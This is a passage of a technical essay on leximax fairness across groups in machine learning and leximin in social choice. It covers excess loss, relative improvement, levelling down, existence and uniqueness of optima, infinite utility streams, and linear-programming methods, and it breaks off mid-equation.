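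The constrained-equal-awards rule gives a person with claim $c_i$ the amount $\min\{c_i, \lambda\}$, and the constrained-equal-losses rule gives $\max\{c_i - \mu, 0\}$, where $\lambda$ or $\mu$ is set so that the awards add up to the estate. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) describes the first as the leximin optimum over awards and the second as the leximin optimum over losses. Leximin over losses raises the smallest loss instead of lowering the largest, but because the total loss is fixed, both aims lead to the same division, in which losses are as equal as possible.

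Whether to compare awards or unmet claims depends partly on how far one trusts the claims. Two people who each claim 100 from an estate of 100 get 50 each under both rules. If the second person claims 140 instead, constrained equal losses gives them 30 and 70, while constrained equal awards still gives 50 each. Comparing unmet claims therefore makes more sense for documented debts than for requests that people can inflate. One use Bandyopadhyay and colleagues have in mind is dividing the remaining global carbon budget, with countries' projected emissions as the claims. Equalising losses would then favour the heaviest emitters. The researchers propose a compromise that guarantees everyone a fixed amount, or their full claim if it is smaller, and divides the rest in proportion to what people are still owed. With claims of 10, 50 and 70 on an estate of 100, a guarantee of 20 gives (10, 38.75,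 51.25), while constrained equal awards gives (10, 45, 45).

The two lists lead to different divisions only because the claims differ. If everyone claimed the same amount, whoever received the least would also fall furthest short of their claim. Groups in machine learning have equal claims if each is judged against perfect prediction, but there are reasons to give each group its own standard.

### Raw loss, excess loss and relative improvement

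Some groups are harder to predict than others, whatever the model. Assuming unlimited data and an unrestricted class of models, *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) splits a group's loss into two parts for two standard loss functions. The first is the loss that remains even under the best predictor for that group, for instance because its labels are noisy. The second depends on how far the shared model's predictions are from that predictor's, and is the only part that changes with the choice of model. If the inputs predict the outcome in the same way in every group, a single model minimizes every group's loss at once.

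A group with very noisy labels can have the largest loss under every model worth considering. If its loss is exactly the same under all of them, the other groups' losses determine the leximax choice. But if its loss differs even slightly between two models, leximax ranks the one with the lower loss for that group higher, however much worse it is for the other groups. Suppose noise keeps group 1's error rate at 0.400 or above, and two models have losses (0.400, 0.35) and (0.401, 0.05). Leximax picks the first model, which lowers group 1's error rate by 0.001 and raises group 2's by 0.30 compared with the second.

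One remedy is to compare each group's *excess loss*, or regret, which is its loss minus its best achievable loss. If group 2's best achievable loss is 0.05, the excess losses are (0, 0.30) and (0.001, 0), and leximax picks the second model. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) and *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) both prefer worst-case regret to worst-case loss for similar reasons.

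Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, use excess loss to compare groups of patients who have had different medical tests. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has had extra tests, the best achievable loss for that group is no higher than for the other, provided the model can ignore the extra tests. In a heart-disease prediction task designed so that the groups' best achievable losses differed, their method had a worst-group excess loss of 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the alternatives. It also had the lowest worst-group raw loss, but it used a different network as well as a different objective.

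The same theorem suggests an objection to using excess losses. Patients with few tests get worse predictions, which a hospital could improve by ordering more tests. Their excess loss can be zero anyway, because it treats the missing information as unavoidable. Anyone deciding what data to collect should look at raw losses, and perhaps anyone who adopts leximax out of concern for the people with the worst outcomes should too.

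*Maximin Relative Improvement* goes a step further and also divides by how much each group could gain. Let $L_g$ be group $g$'s loss under the model being judged, $B_g$ its loss under a simple baseline, and $L_g^*$ its loss under the best available model for that group alone. The group's relative improvement is

$$\rho_g = \frac{B_g - L_g}{B_g - L_g^*}.$$

The score is 0 at the baseline loss, 1 at the group's best achievable loss, and negative if the model does worse than the baseline. Suppose one group has a baseline loss of 0.50 and a best achievable loss of 0.30, and a second group has a baseline loss of 0.45 and a best achievable loss of 0.05.

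| Model | Raw losses | Excess losses | Relative improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0.35, 0.20) | (0.05, 0.15) | (75%, 62.5%) |
| Q | (0.37, 0.14) | (0.07, 0.09) | (65%, 77.5%) |
| R | (0.38, 0.12) | (0.08, 0.07) | (60%, 82.5%) |

Under model P, group 1 is worst off by raw loss and group 2 is worst off by relative improvement. The winning model is P by raw loss, R by excess loss and Q by relative improvement.

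The baseline matters as much as the formula. If group 1's baseline loss were 0.40 instead of 0.50, its relative improvement under P would drop from 75% to 50%, and it would be the worst-off group again. *Maximin Relative Improvement* recommends using either a baseline with no information about the individual, such as the average outcome, or an existing system with fewer inputs. It advises against using a model that is already a compromise between the groups, because the denominator would then no longer measure how informative the inputs are about each group.

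### Relative improvement as a bargain

The argument for this measure treats the groups as bargainers who must agree on one model. If they fail to agree, they all get the baseline, and the most each can hope for is its own best model. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives both sides the same fraction of their greatest possible gain and makes that fraction as large as it can be. For two groups and a convex, compact set of outcomes, it is the only solution with these four properties:

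- *Pareto optimality*: the chosen outcome is Pareto efficient.
- *Symmetry*: exchanging the groups' positions exchanges their results and changes nothing else.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one group's losses by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the choice.
- *Individual monotonicity*: if new models become available and the other group's best achievable loss stays the same, a group does not end up worse off.

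The main attraction of relative improvement is scale invariance. Rescaling each group's utilities separately doesn't change the ordering, whereas leximin on plain utilities is guaranteed to keep the same ordering only when everyone's utilities are rescaled in the same way.

Monotonicity is weaker than the paper's description of it, which is that richer classes of models benefit all groups. Suppose one model lowers both groups' losses by 0.10 from the baseline, and no available model does better for either group. Then a new model becomes available that lowers group 1's loss by 0.30 and group 2's not at all, and the chooser may randomise between the models. The solution moves to reductions of 0.18 for group 1 and 0.06 for group 2, which are 60% of each group's possible gain. Group 2's reduction falls from 0.10 to 0.06 because a better model for group 1 became available. Maximising the smallest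 absolute reduction would have kept both groups' reductions at 0.10.

With three or more groups, no solution has all four properties, and maximising the lowest relative improvement can leave ties, some of them Pareto-inefficient. The paper breaks these ties with leximin on the relative improvements, which is the same as leximax on the shares of possible gain that the groups miss, $1 - \rho_g$. This makes the loss vector unique again, but requires weakening the monotonicity condition and adding a condition about irrelevant alternatives. If the baseline is an available model, no group does worse than it would under the baseline.

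The paper's experiments predict the incomes of full-time workers in the 2018 American Community Survey. The 400 cases combine 50 states, two ways of dividing workers (by sex, or into white and non-white) and four inputs, each used alone. In 26% of cases, one group's possible gain was more than twice the other's. The most striking case is North Dakota, where age is about ten times as informative about the incomes of non-white workers as about those of white workers. There, minimising the worst excess loss gave white workers a relative improvement of −74% and non-white workers 82%, while maximising the worst relative improvement gave both groups 57%.

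Those percentages make the first result look worse than it is. White workers have so little to gain that moving from the first model to the second lowers their loss by only about half as much as it raises non-white workers' loss. The experiments show that the measures often disagree, but equal percentages follow from the definition, so they aren't evidence that the second model is fairer. All the cases have two groups, so they don't test the leximin refinement.

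### Which groups get an entry

A group's average can hide differences inside the group. In the earlier example, leximax prefers M2, with losses (0.30, 0.20, 0.20), to M3, with losses (0.35, 0.05, 0.05). If groups 1 and 2 are the same size and the developer merges them, M2's losses become (0.25, 0.20) and M3's become (0.20, 0.05), so leximax prefers M3.

Splitting a group can raise a model's largest loss but never lower it, since the group's average lies between the averages of its parts. Even splitting a group into two identical halves can change which model leximax prefers. Leximax prefers losses of (0.30, 0.05) to (0.10, 0.30), because the largest losses tie and 0.05 is lower than 0.10. Splitting group 1 in half turns the vectors into (0.30, 0.30, 0.05) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.30), and leximax now prefers the second. The preference changes because group 1 is worst off under one model and best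 off under the other. If a group has the same rank under both models, counting it twice makes no difference.

Groups may also overlap. Diana and colleagues let one person belong to several groups, defined for instance by race, gender and age. In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah allow any set of people to count as a group. Diana and colleagues give overlap as one reason for training a single model. Training a separate model for each group would require groups that don't overlap, and would also require using each person's group membership to make predictions, which can be illegal.

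However, listing overlapping groups does not protect their combinations. Suppose older men, older women, younger men and younger women are equally numerous. One model gets 30% of cases wrong for older women and younger men and 10% for the other two combinations, while another gets 21% wrong for all four. If the vector lists men, women, older people and younger people, every entry is 20% under the first model and 21% under the second, so leximax prefers the first. If the vector lists the four combinations instead, leximax prefers the second, because its highest error rate is 21% rather than 30%.

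Listing every combination soon produces very small groups. If there are 20 groups of 25 people, each with a true error rate of 20%, there is about a 60% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 36% or more. Leximax would then start its comparison with a group that is worst off only by luck. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) finds the same effect in simulations, where measured disparities were larger with 100 groups than with 10 although the true variation was identical.

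Statisticians can reduce the noise by borrowing information from other groups. *SureMap* (2024) explains that a separate average for each group is unbiased but unreliable when the group is small, while one pooled average for everyone is steadier but usually biased. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses an approach between these two and reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations.

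Excess loss and relative improvement are harder to estimate than loss itself, because they also require an estimate of the best achievable loss. Konti and colleagues lower that estimate by a safety margin, which is larger for smaller groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin reduced the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, which added 0.21 to the hospital's measured excess loss. Their method did worse than its rivals in that experiment, and they think unreliable estimates of this kind are a likely reason.

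### The case against equal error rates

Many fairness methods try to make the groups' error rates equal rather than make the largest as small as possible. Diana and colleagues object that equality may require raising one group's error without helping any other, unless the best achievable error is the same for every group. Martinez and colleagues prove more generally that no group does worse under a minimax-optimal model than under a model that gives every group the same loss $r$. The equal-loss model's largest loss is $r$, so the smallest achievable largest loss is at most $r$, and no group's loss under a minimax-optimal model exceeds that smallest value. The same holds for any leximax-optimal model, since it is also minimax-optimal.

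In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call the practice "levelling down" and illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers first relabel some Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. When they can go no further without an unacceptable loss of accuracy, they close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk, which leaves more cancers undetected and benefits no Black patient. Designers who want the most accurate model among those with equal rates have a reason to do this, because changing uncertain predictions in both groups reduces accuracy less than changing confident ones in the disadvantaged group.

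Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In each example, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's fell. A genuine trade-off could also produce that pattern, so it does not by itself show that the advantaged group's loss was unnecessary. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, which is stronger evidence because most of the methods it tested narrowed the gap while lowering the average detection rate for every group.

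If a law or policy does require equal losses, Martinez and colleagues suggest starting from the minimax model and raising the other groups' losses to match the largest. No other available equal-loss model gives any group a lower loss.

Leximax avoids levelling down, but it can't correct a badly chosen loss. In the cancer example, the loss has to weigh missed cases against false alarms. If it counted only missed cases, a system that flagged everyone would have zero loss for both groups. If it counted all errors equally and fewer than 1% of patients had the disease, a system that flagged nobody would be over 99% accurate.

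### Checks on a reported vector

A reviewer should first ask for every group's loss before and after any fairness adjustment. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that developers tend to report only the gap between groups. If that gap shrinks from 0.20 to zero, losses of (0.30, 0.10) could have become either (0.10, 0.10) or (0.30, 0.30).

The comparison also depends on the size of each group and the uncertainty in its loss. If the intervals for the two largest losses overlap widely, the data may not show which group is worst off. How the developers know who belongs to each group matters too. Health systems that lack records of race or ethnicity sometimes use estimated probabilities, and *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that measured disparities can be substantially wrong when those probabilities don't match the true proportions.

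The reviewer can then recompute the ranking with raw losses, excess losses and relative improvements, and again after merging or splitting groups that people might reasonably define differently. If the same model ranks first every time, these choices don't affect the decision. If the top model changes, the developers should explain their choice and say whether they fixed the groups and the baseline before they saw the results.

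A group's loss may also be large because of its mix of cases. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares a subgroup's performance with that of the whole population, reweighted to have the same mix of inputs or outcomes as the subgroup. If the difference disappears, the model does about as well on similar cases elsewhere. The people in the group still bear the larger loss, and the remedy may be better data on those cases.

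## When a leximax optimum exists and when it is unique

Once the groups and the measure of loss are fixed, the menu is a set of loss vectors. A finite menu always has a leximax-optimal option, because any two loss vectors can be compared, and going through the menu while keeping the better option each time leaves one that no other option beats. If a model's weights can vary continuously, or models can be mixed at random, the menu is infinite, and whether an optimum exists depends on the shape of the set.

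### Existence on compact sets

Abernethy and colleagues prove that every non-empty compact set contains a leximax optimum. Their proof follows the stages of the sequential method. For losses, let $S_0$ be the set of available loss vectors, and let $S_k$ contain the vectors in $S_{k-1}$ with the smallest $k$th-largest loss. With $n$ groups, $S_n$ is the set of leximax optima, so it is enough to show that none of the sets $S_k$ is empty.

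A continuous function on a non-empty compact set always reaches its minimum, and the $k$th-largest loss is a continuous function of the loss vector. To prove continuity, suppose every loss changes by at most $\varepsilon$. At least $k$ groups had losses of $x_{(k)}$ or more before the change, so at least $k$ groups have losses of $x_{(k)} - \varepsilon$ or more after it. The $k$th-largest loss therefore falls by at most $\varepsilon$, and applying the same argument to the reverse change shows that it rises by at most $\varepsilon$. These bounds hold even if a different group now occupies rank $k$.

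So the first stage has a minimum, and $S_1$ is not empty. $S_1$ is closed because it is the subset of $S_0$ where a continuous function equals its minimum, and it is bounded because $S_0$ is. $S_1$ is therefore compact, and the same argument applies to every later stage.

Several common cases satisfy the condition. The expected losses of all randomised models built from a finite list form a polytope, which is compact. Error rates on a fixed dataset take only finitely many values, so an optimum exists however many models there are. For models with continuous parameters, *Maximin Relative Improvement* gives sufficient conditions. The parameters must range over a compact convex set, and the loss on each example must be non-negative, continuous and convex in the parameters. The loss must also stay below some function of the example whose average is finite in every group. The group averages are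 then continuous in the parameters, so the set of loss vectors is compact.

An open set of loss vectors may have no leximax optimum. If two groups' losses can take any values strictly between 0.2 and 0.5, every option is worse than one slightly closer to (0.2, 0.2). A minimax optimum can also exist without a leximax one. Suppose the available vectors are $(0.3, s)$ with $0.1 < s \le 0.3$. All of them are minimax optima because their largest loss is 0.3, but for each one there is another with a smaller second loss.

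Training a classifier can run into the same problem. The logistic loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive if the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. Suppose a model has one weight $w$, and every example has margin $w$ in group 1 and $2w$ in group 2. Any positive $w$ classifies every example correctly, so the data are separable. The losses are $\log(1+e^{-w})$ and $\log(1+e^{-2w})$, which are about 0.0067 and 0.000045 at $w = 5$. Both keep falling as $w$ grows, approaching zero without reaching it, so a larger weight is always better and no weight is leximax-optimal. Limiting $w$ to at most 10 restores an optimum, at $w = 10$, but the limit then determines which model is optimal.

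### One loss vector or several

Two leximax-optimal options always tie, so their sorted loss vectors are identical, but different groups may bear the losses. If the menu is (0.30, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.30), both options are optimal. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected losses of (0.20, 0.20), which is better than either option.

The same averaging shows that a convex set has at most one optimal loss vector, which is another theorem of Abernethy and colleagues. Suppose two different vectors $x$ and $y$ are both optimal. Let $m$ be the largest loss that either vector gives to a group whose losses differ between them. We can assume that $x$ gives this loss to such a group. The midpoint $z = (x+y)/2$ is in the set because the set is convex. Each group whose losses differ gets the average of two unequal numbers, neither above $m$, so its loss under $z$ is strictly below $m$. The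 other groups' losses are unchanged. The vectors $x$ and $z$ therefore have the same losses above $m$, but $z$ has fewer losses equal to $m$. At the first rank where their sorted vectors differ, $z$ has the smaller loss, so $x$ is not optimal, which is a contradiction.

For example, if $x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $y = (0.4, 0.1, 0.3)$, then $m = 0.3$ and the midpoint is $(0.4, 0.2, 0.2)$. The midpoint ties with both $x$ and $y$ at the first rank and is better at the second, where it has 0.2 and they have 0.3.

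The loss vectors of trained models need not form a convex set, even if the loss is convex in the parameters. Let $\theta$ range from 0 to 1, and let the two groups' losses be $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$. The available vectors lie on a curve that does not contain the average of its two ends, (0.5, 0.5). But $\theta = 0.5$ gives (0.25, 0.25), which is better for both groups. *Maximin Relative Improvement* proves this in general under the conditions above. Averaging the parameters of several models gives each group a loss no larger than the average of its losses under those models, so if an average of loss vectors is not itself available, some single model is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. The optimum over all such averages must then belong to a single model, and by the midpoint argument its loss vector is unique. A developer who uses a convex loss therefore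 gains nothing by randomising between models, although randomising can help with error rates, which are not convex in the parameters.

A unique loss vector does not imply a unique model. Two classifiers with the same loss vector can each misclassify 30 of the 100 people in a group, but not the same 30. Leximax ranks them equally, although people in the group may prefer one to the other. *Maximin Relative Improvement* notes that models with more parameters than the data can determine may also reach the same losses with many different parameter values. These models can then make different predictions on new cases.

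### When minimising the largest loss is enough

If only one model minimises the largest loss, it is the leximax-optimal model, because every leximax optimum is a minimax optimum. *Maximin Relative Improvement* uses this to show that the two criteria coincide for relative improvements when the loss is strictly convex, and the proof carries over to raw losses. A function is strictly convex if its value at the midpoint of two different points is below the average of its values at those points. Suppose two different models both minimised the largest loss. Averaging their parameters would give a model whose loss for every group is below that minimum, which is impossible.

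The earlier conditions still apply, including a compact convex set of parameters. The important condition is that every group's average loss is strictly convex in the parameters. A loss that is strictly convex in the prediction does not guarantee this. Squared error in linear regression satisfies the condition if the features are linearly independent within each group.

The condition fails if nobody in group 1 has taken a particular medical test and the data record missing results as zero. Suppose group 1's loss is $0.3 + a^2$ and group 2's is $0.1 + a^2 + b^2$, where $b$ is the error in the test's weight and $a$ is the error in another weight. Minimising the largest loss requires $a = 0$ but allows any $b$ up to about 0.45 in size, so group 2's loss could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. Leximax also requires $b = 0$. Its extra comparisons therefore matter most when part of the model doesn't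 affect some groups.

### Why no single number can replace the ordering

When there are two or more groups and losses can be any real numbers, no function, even a discontinuous one, can give each loss vector a single score so that a lower score always means a better vector under leximax. With one group, the loss itself is such a score.

Suppose that $V$ were such a score. For each number $t$ above 0 and up to 1, compare $(t, 0, \dots, 0)$ with $(t, t, \dots, t)$. Their largest losses tie and the first vector wins at the second rank, so $V(t, 0, \dots, 0) < V(t, t, \dots, t)$. Some fraction $q(t)$ lies strictly between the two scores. Now take any $s < t$. A vector whose largest loss is $s$ beats every vector whose largest loss is $t$, so

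$$V(s,0,\dots,0) < q(s) < V(s,s,\dots,s) < V(t,0,\dots,0) < q(t) < V(t,t,\dots,t).$$

So $q(s)$ and $q(t)$ are different, and every real number between 0 and 1 has its own fraction. The fractions are countable, meaning that a single infinite list can include them all, but Georg Cantor proved that no list can include all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions, so $V$ cannot exist.

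The argument uses only losses between 0 and 1, so restricting losses to that range does not avoid its conclusion. Any training objective that reduces a loss vector to one number must therefore rank some pair of vectors differently from leximax. Its minimiser may still be the leximax optimum on a particular set, or approach it in a limit, as sometimes happens with the exponential loss.

If the set of vectors is countable, a score always exists. List the vectors as $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and let the score of $x$ be the sum of $2^{-i}$ over every $v_i$ that beats $x$. If $x$ beats $y$, every vector that beats $x$ also beats $y$. The score of $y$ also includes the term for $x$, which the score of $x$ does not, so $y$ has the higher score. This construction doesn't help in computing a score, because it requires already knowing the ranking.

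### Scores that work on a finite menu

On a finite menu, familiar formulas work if they are steep enough. Take the exponential sum $\sum_i \exp(c x_i)$, and let $\delta$ be the smallest gap between any two different losses on the menu. Suppose $x$ beats $y$ at rank $k$. Then $x_{(k)} \le y_{(k)} - \delta$, and none of $x$'s later losses is larger than $x_{(k)}$. From rank $k$ on, $x$ contributes at most $n \exp(c\,y_{(k)} - c\delta)$ to its sum, while the single loss $y_{(k)}$ contributes $\exp(c\,y_{(k)})$. The exponential sum therefore gives the leximax ranking whenever

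$$c \ge \frac{\ln n}{\delta}.$$

The power sum $\sum_i x_i^p$ works the same way for nonnegative losses if $p > \ln n / \ln r$, where $r$ is the smallest ratio of a positive loss on the menu to a smaller positive one. The inequality must be strict because a loss of zero adds nothing to a power sum. For example, if the menu consists of (0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), the bound is 1, and the two tie at $p = 1$.

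An *ordered weighted average* multiplies the largest loss by one weight, the second-largest by a smaller weight and so on. Ronald Yager introduced these averages in 1988 and used them to represent leximin in 1997. The weights work much like place values in a number. The losses of M1, M2 and M3 are all multiples of 0.05 between 0.05 and 0.35, so the seven possible values can be written as the digits 0 to 6. In descending order of loss, M2 becomes 533, M1 becomes 551 and M3 becomes 600. Reading these as base 7 numbers gives the largest loss a weight of 49, the second-largest 7 and the smallest 1. The leximax-optimal model is M2, which has the smallest number.

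| Score (lower is better) | M1 | M2 | M3 | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.190 | 0.170 | 0.128 | M3, M2, M1 |
| Sum of cubes | 0.0550 | 0.0430 | 0.0431 | M2, M3, M1 |
| Sum of eighth powers, times 100,000 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 22.5 | M2, M1, M3 |
| Exponential sum, $c = 10$ | 42.9 | 34.9 | 36.4 | M2, M3, M1 |
| Exponential sum, $c = 22$ | 1,479 | 898 | 2,214 | M2, M1, M3 |
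| Weights 49, 7 and 1 | 16.90 | 16.30 | 17.55 | M2, M1, M3 |

With three groups and a gap of 0.05, the formula requires $c$ to be at least 21.97. At $c = 10$ the exponential sum picks the leximax winner but, unlike leximax, ranks M3 above M1. Someone who needs only the best option can often use a smaller $c$ than someone who needs the whole ranking.

The required steepness grows quickly as the gaps shrink. If two groups have 997 and 1,000 people, their error rates can differ by as little as about one in a million, and the formula then gives a $c$ of nearly 700,000. The digit method has a similar problem. With 20 groups and 100 possible losses, its first weight is $10^{38}$ times its last, and ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, would round away the contributions of the lower ranks. Comparing sorted vectors directly is usually safer.

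### Infinitely many people or generations

With infinitely many people, even the definition fails, because some lists of values cannot be sorted. Economists have studied this case mainly for an endless stream of generations' utilities, so the rule here is leximin. Sorting the stream (1, 0, 0, 0, …) from lowest to highest would put infinitely many zeros first, and the list would never reach the 1. The stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) has no lowest utility, so its sorted list would have no first entry.

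Treating everyone alike also becomes harder. If the second generation's utility in the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) rises from 0 to 1, the new stream is better by strong Pareto. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, and full anonymity would make them equally good. Most writers therefore require only *finite anonymity*, under which reordering finitely many generations makes no difference.

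Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2005), in *Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, define a leximin ranking that only requires sorting finitely many utilities. One stream is at least as good as another if, for some $T$, it does at least as well by leximin on the first $T$ generations and gives every later generation at least as much. They prove that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and Hammond equity exactly when it agrees with this relation on every pair the relation ranks. But the relation leaves many pairs unranked, such as (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, …) and (0, 2, 1, 2, 1, …), because each stream gives more than the other to infinitely many generations.

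Geir Asheim and Bertil Tungodden's 2004 versions compare the first $T$ generations for every sufficiently large $T$. They rank the first of those streams higher, because its lowest utility is always 1 and the other's is 0. They still cannot rank a stream that repeats 1, 0, 0, 1 against one that repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, because which stream is better keeps changing as $T$ grows.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete, transitive ranking satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and Bossert and colleagues obtain complete versions of leximin in the same way. They start from a partial ranking and extend it to every pair using Arrow's variant of a theorem by Edward Szpilrajn. The proof depends on the axiom of choice, which allows choosing an element from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for choosing, so it establishes that a ranking exists without showing how a particular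 pair compares.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, shows that this reliance on choice is unavoidable, even if the ranking is required to favour one stream over another only when every generation is better off. Suppose such a ranking were measurable, so that when two streams are drawn at random, with utilities uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that the first ranks higher is well defined. Finite reorderings make no difference to the ranking, so by a zero-one law this chance is 0 or 1. It can't be 1, since the second stream has the same chance of ranking higher. Almost all pairs therefore tie, and some stream $x^*$ ties with almost every other. Now take a set of streams with total probability above one half that leaves room to raise every generation's utility slightly, so that the raised streams also have total probability above one half. Almost all of the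 original streams tie with $x^*$, so their raised versions rank above it. These raised versions can't be among the streams that tie with $x^*$, so the two sets' probabilities would add up to more than 1. The ranking therefore cannot be measurable. The axioms used for almost all of classical analysis include only a weak form of choice, and they cannot prove that a non-measurable set exists.

Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, show that a complete ranking can satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity while strictly ranking almost every pair. Zame had claimed that almost all pairs tie, in the sense of outer measure, under any such ranking, measurable or not. His argument assumed that if two sets contain no measurable subset of positive measure, neither does their union, which can fail when the sets are not measurable. The impossibility of an explicit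 ranking still holds, because its proof uses this assumption only for measurable sets.

In 2010, Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion by showing that these rankings imply the existence of a *non-Ramsey* collection of infinite sets of whole numbers, meaning that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it. *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020) notes that this holds even if each generation has only two possible utilities. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) proves that neither the existence of a non-measurable set nor that of a non-Ramsey collection implies that such a ranking exists, so a complete ranking needs more of the axiom of choice than either of them does.

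Giving up anonymity helps on some utility scales. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* constructs an explicit, complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and strong equity, provided that every set of possible utilities has a lowest member, as with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The ranking compares two streams at the earliest generation that has more than 0 in one and exactly 0 in the other, and prefers the stream where that generation has more. If there is no such generation, the threshold becomes 1, then 2, and so on. This ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 1, 1, …), so the first generation's gain outweighs the losses of all the others, which an advocate of leximin would not want. If the scale contains an endlessly descending sequence, as any interval of real numbers does, a complete ranking with both properties again implies that a non-Ramsey collection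 exists. The paper also proves that a real-valued score can satisfy strong equity on infinite streams only if the set of possible utilities is countable. Its proof, like the one for finite vectors, relies on there being only countably many fractions.

In *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams*, Asheim and Zuber (2012) give up part of the Pareto principle instead. Their ranking is explicit, complete and transitive, and it treats any two rearrangements of a stream as equally good. It disregards every generation that has infinitely many others below it. More exactly, let $\ell$ be the lower limit of the stream, the lowest level that utilities keep returning to or approaching. If only finitely many generations fall below $\ell$, the rule lowers every utility above $\ell$ to $\ell$. If infinitely many do, it keeps only those generations. The resulting utilities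 can then be sorted and compared by leximin.

Asheim and Zuber defend this by leximin's own reasoning that if the worse-off always take priority, a generation with infinitely many others below it has little claim to priority. A serious drawback is that the streams (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 0, 0, …) tie, and so do (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/6, …), although every generation has twice as much in the first stream of the second pair. Full anonymity makes something like this unavoidable, since it conflicts even with the principle that a stream is better if every generation gains.

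Lauwers (2011), in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, questions whether full anonymity suits generations that follow one another in time. Suppose that in one stream generations 1, 10, 100 and so on have utility 0 and the rest have 1, and that a second stream swaps the 0s and 1s. The streams are rearrangements of each other, so full anonymity makes them equally good, although almost every generation does well in the first and badly in the second. Toyotaka Sakai's 2010 versions of leximin avoid such ties by keeping completeness and strong Pareto, but they give up transitivity. Asheim and Zuber leave open whether a complete leximin ranking could take more generations into account and still treat them impartially in some suitable sense.

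## Computing an exact optimum when options can be mixed

When models from a finite list can be mixed at random, a short series of linear programmes finds the leximax optimum exactly. There are infinitely many mixtures, so they cannot all be compared one at a time, but their expected losses form a polytope, which linear programmes can search. A linear programme minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard software solves very large ones.

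### The sequential method

The *sequential method* carries out the elimination described earlier, with one stage for each of the $n$ groups. Stage $k$ minimises the $k$th-largest loss over the options whose $i$th-largest loss is at most $\gamma_i$ for every $i < k$, and sets $\gamma_k$ to the minimum. After stage $n$, the method returns any option that attains the last minimum.

If a leximax optimum exists, the possible outputs are exactly the leximax-optimal options. Abernethy and colleagues prove this by induction. Let $x^*$ be leximax-optimal, and suppose that $\gamma_i = x^*_{(i)}$ for every $i < k$. Then $x^*$ meets the bounds at stage $k$, so $\gamma_k$ is at most $x^*_{(k)}$. It can't be smaller, because an option that met the bounds and had a smaller $k$th-largest loss would do at least as well as $x^*$ at every earlier rank. That option would then beat $x^*$ at the first rank where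 they differed, contradicting the optimality of $x^*$. Therefore $\gamma_k = x^*_{(k)}$. Stage 1 has no bounds, so the same argument proves the base case.

An option returned at stage $n$ has sorted losses no larger than those of $x^*$ at any rank. Since $x^*$ is leximax-optimal, none of those losses can be smaller either, so the two sorted vectors are identical and the returned option is also optimal. Conversely, every leximax-optimal option meets all the bounds and attains $\gamma_n$, so the method could return it.

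### Why the stages use sums

Solving the stages efficiently requires convexity, although the proof does not. On a polytope, stage 1 is a linear programme that minimises $\tau$ subject to every group's loss being at most $\tau$. Stage 2 is harder because a bound on the second-largest loss is not a convex constraint, so two models can both satisfy it when their mixture does not. In an example from Diana and colleagues, two models have group errors (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Each has a second-largest error of 0, but mixing them equally gives (0.25, 0.25), with a second-largest error of 0.25.

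The remedy is to bound the sum of the $k$ largest losses,

$$s_k(x) = x_{(1)} + \dots + x_{(k)} = \max_{|S| = k} \sum_{i \in S} x_i,$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of $k$ groups. A bound on this maximum is the same as a bound on each of the sums inside it. Each sum is linear, so if two models satisfy all the bounds, every mixture of them does too.

Minimising $s_1$, then $s_2$ and so on gives the leximax optimum, because if two sorted vectors first differ at rank $k$, their running sums also first differ at $k$, in the same direction. Ogryczak, Pióro and Tomaszewski (2005), in *Telecommunications network design and max-min optimization problem*, use this equivalence to allocate network capacity, and Diana and colleagues prove a version for group errors.

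The equivalence also explains why the second-largest loss is convex over the options that remain after stage 1. These options all have the same largest loss $\gamma_1$, so their second-largest loss is the convex function $s_2(x) - \gamma_1$. In the example, only the equal mixture minimises the largest error, so it is the only option left after stage 1.

### The linear programme for stage $k$

Let $p_j$ be the probability of using model $j$, and let $L_i(p)$ be group $i$'s expected loss, which is the average of its losses under the models, weighted by these probabilities. Stage $k$ is

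$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \eta_k \\
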